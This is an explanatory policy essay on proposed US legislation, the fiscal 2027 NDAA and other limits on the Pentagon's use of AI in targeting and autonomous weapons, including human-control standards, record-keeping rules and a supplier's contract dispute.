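The previous defense authorization act, for fiscal year 2026, already constrains the Pentagon in a small way by requiring it to tell Congress whenever it waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

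A directive gives less protection. In Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, warned that directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" by the executive branch without Congress's approval. "Quietly" is a little too strong for this directive because the Pentagon must report changes to it, but being told about a change doesn't give Congress the power to stop it.

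A law can also fail to limit the Pentagon. Congress can withhold money from a program that breaks the rules, but it first has to learn of the breach, and much of the evidence about targeting is secret. If the law is vaguely worded, officials can also decide for themselves what counts as compliance.

### Six Senate bills

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills on military AI that senators introduced in May and June 2026. Tom Cotton is the only Republican sponsor.

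| Bill | Sponsors | Approach | What it would mean for a system that acts while a person monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense (RAIDA) Act | Coons, Reed | Testing and certification | Some weapons under continuous supervision could skip review |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Schiff | A clear chain of command | Operators must be able to switch it off and assess whether its output is lawful |
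| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Three bans | No lethal force without appropriate human judgment, unless the defense secretary grants a waiver |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Oversight and audits | A person must look again at uncertain or unusual outputs |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Design and testing | Operators must understand the setting, and the Pentagon must keep targeting records |
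| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act | Kelly, Cotton | Research on personnel | No direct limit |

None of the six clearly forbids AI from starting an attack while a person monitors it. For example, a munition might circle over a valley and dive at an enemy radar unless its operator presses an abort button. Schiff's bill would require a designated commander to be responsible for the attack, but it would let one commander be responsible for a whole "class of engagements". That commander could therefore accept responsibility for every attack on a radar before any radar had appeared.

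Schiff's other demand, that operators assess whether a strike is lawful, is harder to meet. An operator can't do that properly in 30 seconds when the target is beside a clinic. The bill sets no minimum time, but officials might have to slow the system down if they took that duty seriously.

Under the Coons-Reed bill, a weapon could get less scrutiny because people monitor it. The bill exempts certain weapons from its legal and review requirements if people supervise them continuously, the defense secretary finds them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, and Congress is notified and does not object. The exemption is reasonable for a ship's gun with a long record. But it would also let supervision replace review for a new munition, even though a review should check, among other things, whether the supervision works.

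Gillibrand's rule on uncertain outputs would bring back human approval where it is most useful. If software gave only a 55% probability that an antenna belonged to a radar, someone would have to examine it. But the rule wouldn't catch mistakes that the software doesn't flag as uncertain, such as the outdated label on the school in Minab.

Slotkin's bill contains the only numerical comparison between AI and human performance. The defense secretary could waive the ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgment in "extraordinary circumstances", but only if the system made no more errors than trained people doing the same job. Maven's older results for tanks would have failed such a test. The comparison would be reliable only for the conditions tested, because a system that outperforms people in the desert may do worse in snow.

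Kelly's bill comes closest to defining human control. It would require operators and commanders to understand the situation in which they use a weapon, and designers to help them do so. Kelly would also give the Pentagon's civilian-harm office a basis in law. That would be valuable after the staff cuts under Hegseth, though it wouldn't guarantee the office enough people.

The WARP Act orders an assessment of how AI affects the people who work with it, including where it weakens their skills. This assessment could supply evidence that the other bills lack. Those bills rely on human judgment as the main safeguard, but nobody knows how well officers will spot a mislabelled target after five years of letting software do the first search.

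### What the Senate committee adopted

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The Republican majority accepted provisions that mostly follow the Coons-Reed bill and include substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The text covers both autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, so it is broader than Directive 3000.09. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The committee defines this partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system".

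An operator with a working abort button can do all three, so the committee's text would apparently allow AI to start an attack under human monitoring. The definition also requires the operator to understand the operational context. Someone who sees a dot on a map but doesn't know a village surrounds it wouldn't meet that requirement.

The committee's text may be stricter about weapons that nobody monitors. It requires fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and enough data for the people in charge to follow what the system is doing. A munition that has lost its radio link provides neither. A strict reading could therefore rule out unsupervised weapons, which the directive allows with senior approval. But officials could argue that the rule concerns design, and that a munition complies if its link works in normal conditions. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these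 technologies, so it probably didn't intend the strict reading.

#### Would codifying the directive keep people in the kill chain?

Small Wars Journal reports that Kelly's provision would write Directive 3000.09 into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish the senior review of autonomous weapons by rewriting its own policy. The provision wouldn't require a person to approve each strike, because the 2023 directive, whose standard it copies, never did. The journal therefore goes too far in saying that the provision would override Trump's June order by keeping people in the kill chain.

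The committee's text of the bill gives some detail about what "appropriate levels of human judgment" would look like, although NOTUS reports that the bill does not. The text sets up two tiers of risk, with a level of human judgment for each, and would require reviewers to place every system in one of them. It also lists what operators must be able to do, but an operator with only four seconds to act could still meet those requirements.

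#### Records and incident reports

The most useful part may be the rule that would require systems to keep the data and logic behind each target selection. Investigators could then determine whether AI had played a part in a strike, which the US military has not always been able to say, and calculate an error rate for strikes that used AI.

The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For example, if an operator aborts a strike because the software has mistaken a weather station for a radar, engineers elsewhere could learn from the error before the software repeats it.

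On lethal force, the committee adopted Slotkin's ban without the waiver. Just Security calls this version stronger, and formally it is. But Slotkin's error-rate test was a condition of the waiver, so the committee seems to have dropped the only numerical standard too. How much the remaining ban restricts depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The committee also banned AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but did not adopt Gillibrand's proposal to ban it from helping to choose nuclear targets.

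### What the House would add

The House bill would cover earlier steps in the targeting process. Section 1524, from Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That plainly includes Maven. It would also include software that adds radars to a strike plan unless an officer objects, an arrangement the current directive barely addresses.

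Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, explained to Air & Space Forces Magazine why lawmakers want this. He said planners used to use software to suggest a way to attack a single target, but now use it to suggest which targets to attack, which weapons to use, and how to arrange the strikes.

The weakness of Section 1524 is that the Pentagon would write the rules. The new directive would have to cover human responsibility, traceability, testing, training and human intervention, but the House bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. The Senate text puts more of the standard into law and focuses on the use of force itself. A compromise that applied the Senate's requirements to all the software the House lists would be stricter than either bill.

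Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it will be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy may be out of date within six months. These concerns are a good reason not to write a particular accuracy figure or technique into law, but rules on records or training make sense whatever model the Pentagon uses. Congress can also correct its mistakes in the next year's act.

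### Nobody sets a time for review

Neither chamber's bill sets a minimum time for operators to examine a target or limits how many targets one person may supervise. According to Just Security, the proposals don't specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs for human involvement to work as a safeguard. The Senate text would apparently allow a system to start 40 attacks in an hour with one operator watching all of them.

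ARI's proposed minimum of five seconds would be the first such number in law. An operator could press a button in that time but would need much longer to look for a clinic. Congress could instead limit each operator's workload according to the type of target, with no limit for missile defence and a strict one for buildings. The Pentagon would probably resist, since the US military tends to object to restrictions on the pace or scale of its operations. Witnesses told members of Congress in September that human approval alone may not be enough, but by then both bills had taken shape.

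The bills also don't systematically require the Pentagon to assess how an AI system might harm civilians before using it, or to investigate AI's role when civilians die. They focus on the law of war, which doesn't govern every US strike. In the Caribbean and the Pacific, US forces have killed more than 200 people on suspicion of drug trafficking, outside any armed conflict, and Just Security points out that human rights law applies there instead.

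The separate House proposal calls for a non-AI check on AI-generated targets. It more directly addresses the kind of failure that killed the children in Minab than most of the Senate text does, provided that the check doesn't rely on another copy of the same old record.

### Is there a fiscal 2027 act?

There was probably no fiscal 2027 act in early December 2026, so none of these provisions bound the Pentagon.

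The delay is mainly about the war in Iran, not AI. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill in protest at the war, with a vote of 50 to 46 that fell short of the 60 the bill needed (DeCamp, 2026, *Senate Democrats Block Advancement of $1.1 Trillion NDAA Over Iran War*). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Even Kelly voted against the committee's bill, which contained his provision, saying that Congress couldn't write the administration "another blank check".

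House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed voting bill that would tighten identification rules. Trump has said he won't sign other legislation until it passes. The dispute over voter ID could therefore keep the rules on targeting software from becoming law.

By 15 October the bill had passed only the full House and the Senate committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's official page for the legislation, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, lists the House bill but no compromise text.

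Congress can move quickly in the final stage. In 2025, Trump signed the final text eight days after the House passed it. But that House vote was 312 to 112, a much wider margin than this year's. Negotiators may also drop or soften any of the AI provisions to reach a deal. If no act passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, both bills expire and would have to be reintroduced.

### Can companies set limits?

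Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its AI through its contract, and refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. According to Just Security, the Pentagon rejected those safeguards in February 2026, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. The label is normally for suppliers that might expose military systems to spying or sabotage, which is a different problem from refusing a customer's terms.

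Anthropic went to court over the designation. The case matters to other suppliers because a company that could lose its government business over a contract clause will hesitate to ask for one. But even a complete victory for Anthropic would settle only how the government may treat a reluctant supplier, so it wouldn't determine what the Pentagon may do with AI that other companies willingly provide.

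The Pentagon argues, with good reason, that an elected government should decide how to use the tools it buys, within the law. Voters can remove a president or a senator but not a company's chief executive, and officers planning a campaign need to know that a supplier won't object halfway through. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden missions, a headquarters using products from six suppliers would have to follow six private policies as well as the law.

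Congress has not specified in law how much of a targeting decision AI may take over, and Pentagon policy permits autonomous weapons once senior officials approve them. A contract that allows any lawful use of an AI product therefore leaves the Pentagon to decide most of the limits on its own use. A clause in which the Pentagon promises to follow its own policy adds little, because the Pentagon can rewrite the policy.

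A supplier may also know about flaws in its model that the customer doesn't. If its engineers have seen the model invent facts under pressure, their refusal to let it choose targets is a product warning that a sensible buyer would want to hear. Such a refusal is easier to defend than one made on moral grounds alone, though suppliers often have both reasons.

One company's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from using language models in targeting. The Pentagon immediately contracted with OpenAI, and xAI's Grok was working in Maven by mid-June. If every leading company refused, the effect would be greater, but the Pentagon would still have Maven's separate vision models. Suppliers also struggle to check whether a customer follows their terms, as Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude's role in the Minab strike suggests.

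### Can other countries set limits?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks had not produced a treaty by August 2026.

The talks proceed by consensus, so any participating state, including the United States and Russia, can block an agreement. Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere without them, as states did over landmines in the 1990s. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States never joined the landmine ban. It accepted the weaker landmine rules in a protocol to the Geneva convention, so the talks can produce law that binds US forces when Washington agrees.

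The draft articles that the United States has co-sponsored restate limits that it already accepts.

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries have endorsed. The declaration isn't legally binding, so it serves mainly as a public standard that allies and senators can cite when they ask whether the Pentagon still does what the United States has urged other countries to do.

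Allies also have some practical influence because, as Gallego warned, they could restrict access to their bases and airspace after an accident. Such restrictions would hurt operations more than a critical UN vote, but they would probably come only after people had died.

### Who checks the Pentagon from inside?

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in the peacetime US military. The command is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces faster than the ordinary buying process allows, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026).

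According to a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. The mission statement doesn't mention human judgment or civilian harm, so the command should not be seen as a new safeguard.

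A full combatant command needs authority from Congress, which gives lawmakers a chance to attach conditions. The memo included a plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. But even without legislation, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so he could probably set up much of the organisation.

Congress may give the command more power. The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command and make it responsible for developing doctrine, according to the Arms Control Association. The House would have another Pentagon body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, write doctrine for uncrewed systems, requiring only that it comply with safety and legal requirements. Under either plan, people whose job is to get more autonomous systems into use could write the guidance on how officers should monitor them.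 They would know the technology well but have little reason to recommend a slow review.

Hegseth had already reorganised procurement in July, when he ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A single manager can stop different offices from buying incompatible drones, but could also repeat a bad choice across every service.

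The main internal check on autonomous weapons is still the senior review under Directive 3000.09, unless the update that Trump ordered has changed it. The reviewers would be outside the new command. But the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, who gave Maven a permanent place in the budget, can waive their review in an urgent case. He is also responsible for moving quickly, though nobody has shown that he has misused the waiver.

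Targeting software has no equivalent review. Cameron Stanley, whose office oversees Maven, also promotes it to Congress. His staff probably know the software's faults better than anyone, but they aren't independent judges of whether it is ready for war.

The Senate committee would require a more independent examiner, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to establish that autonomous weapons and targeting AI work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
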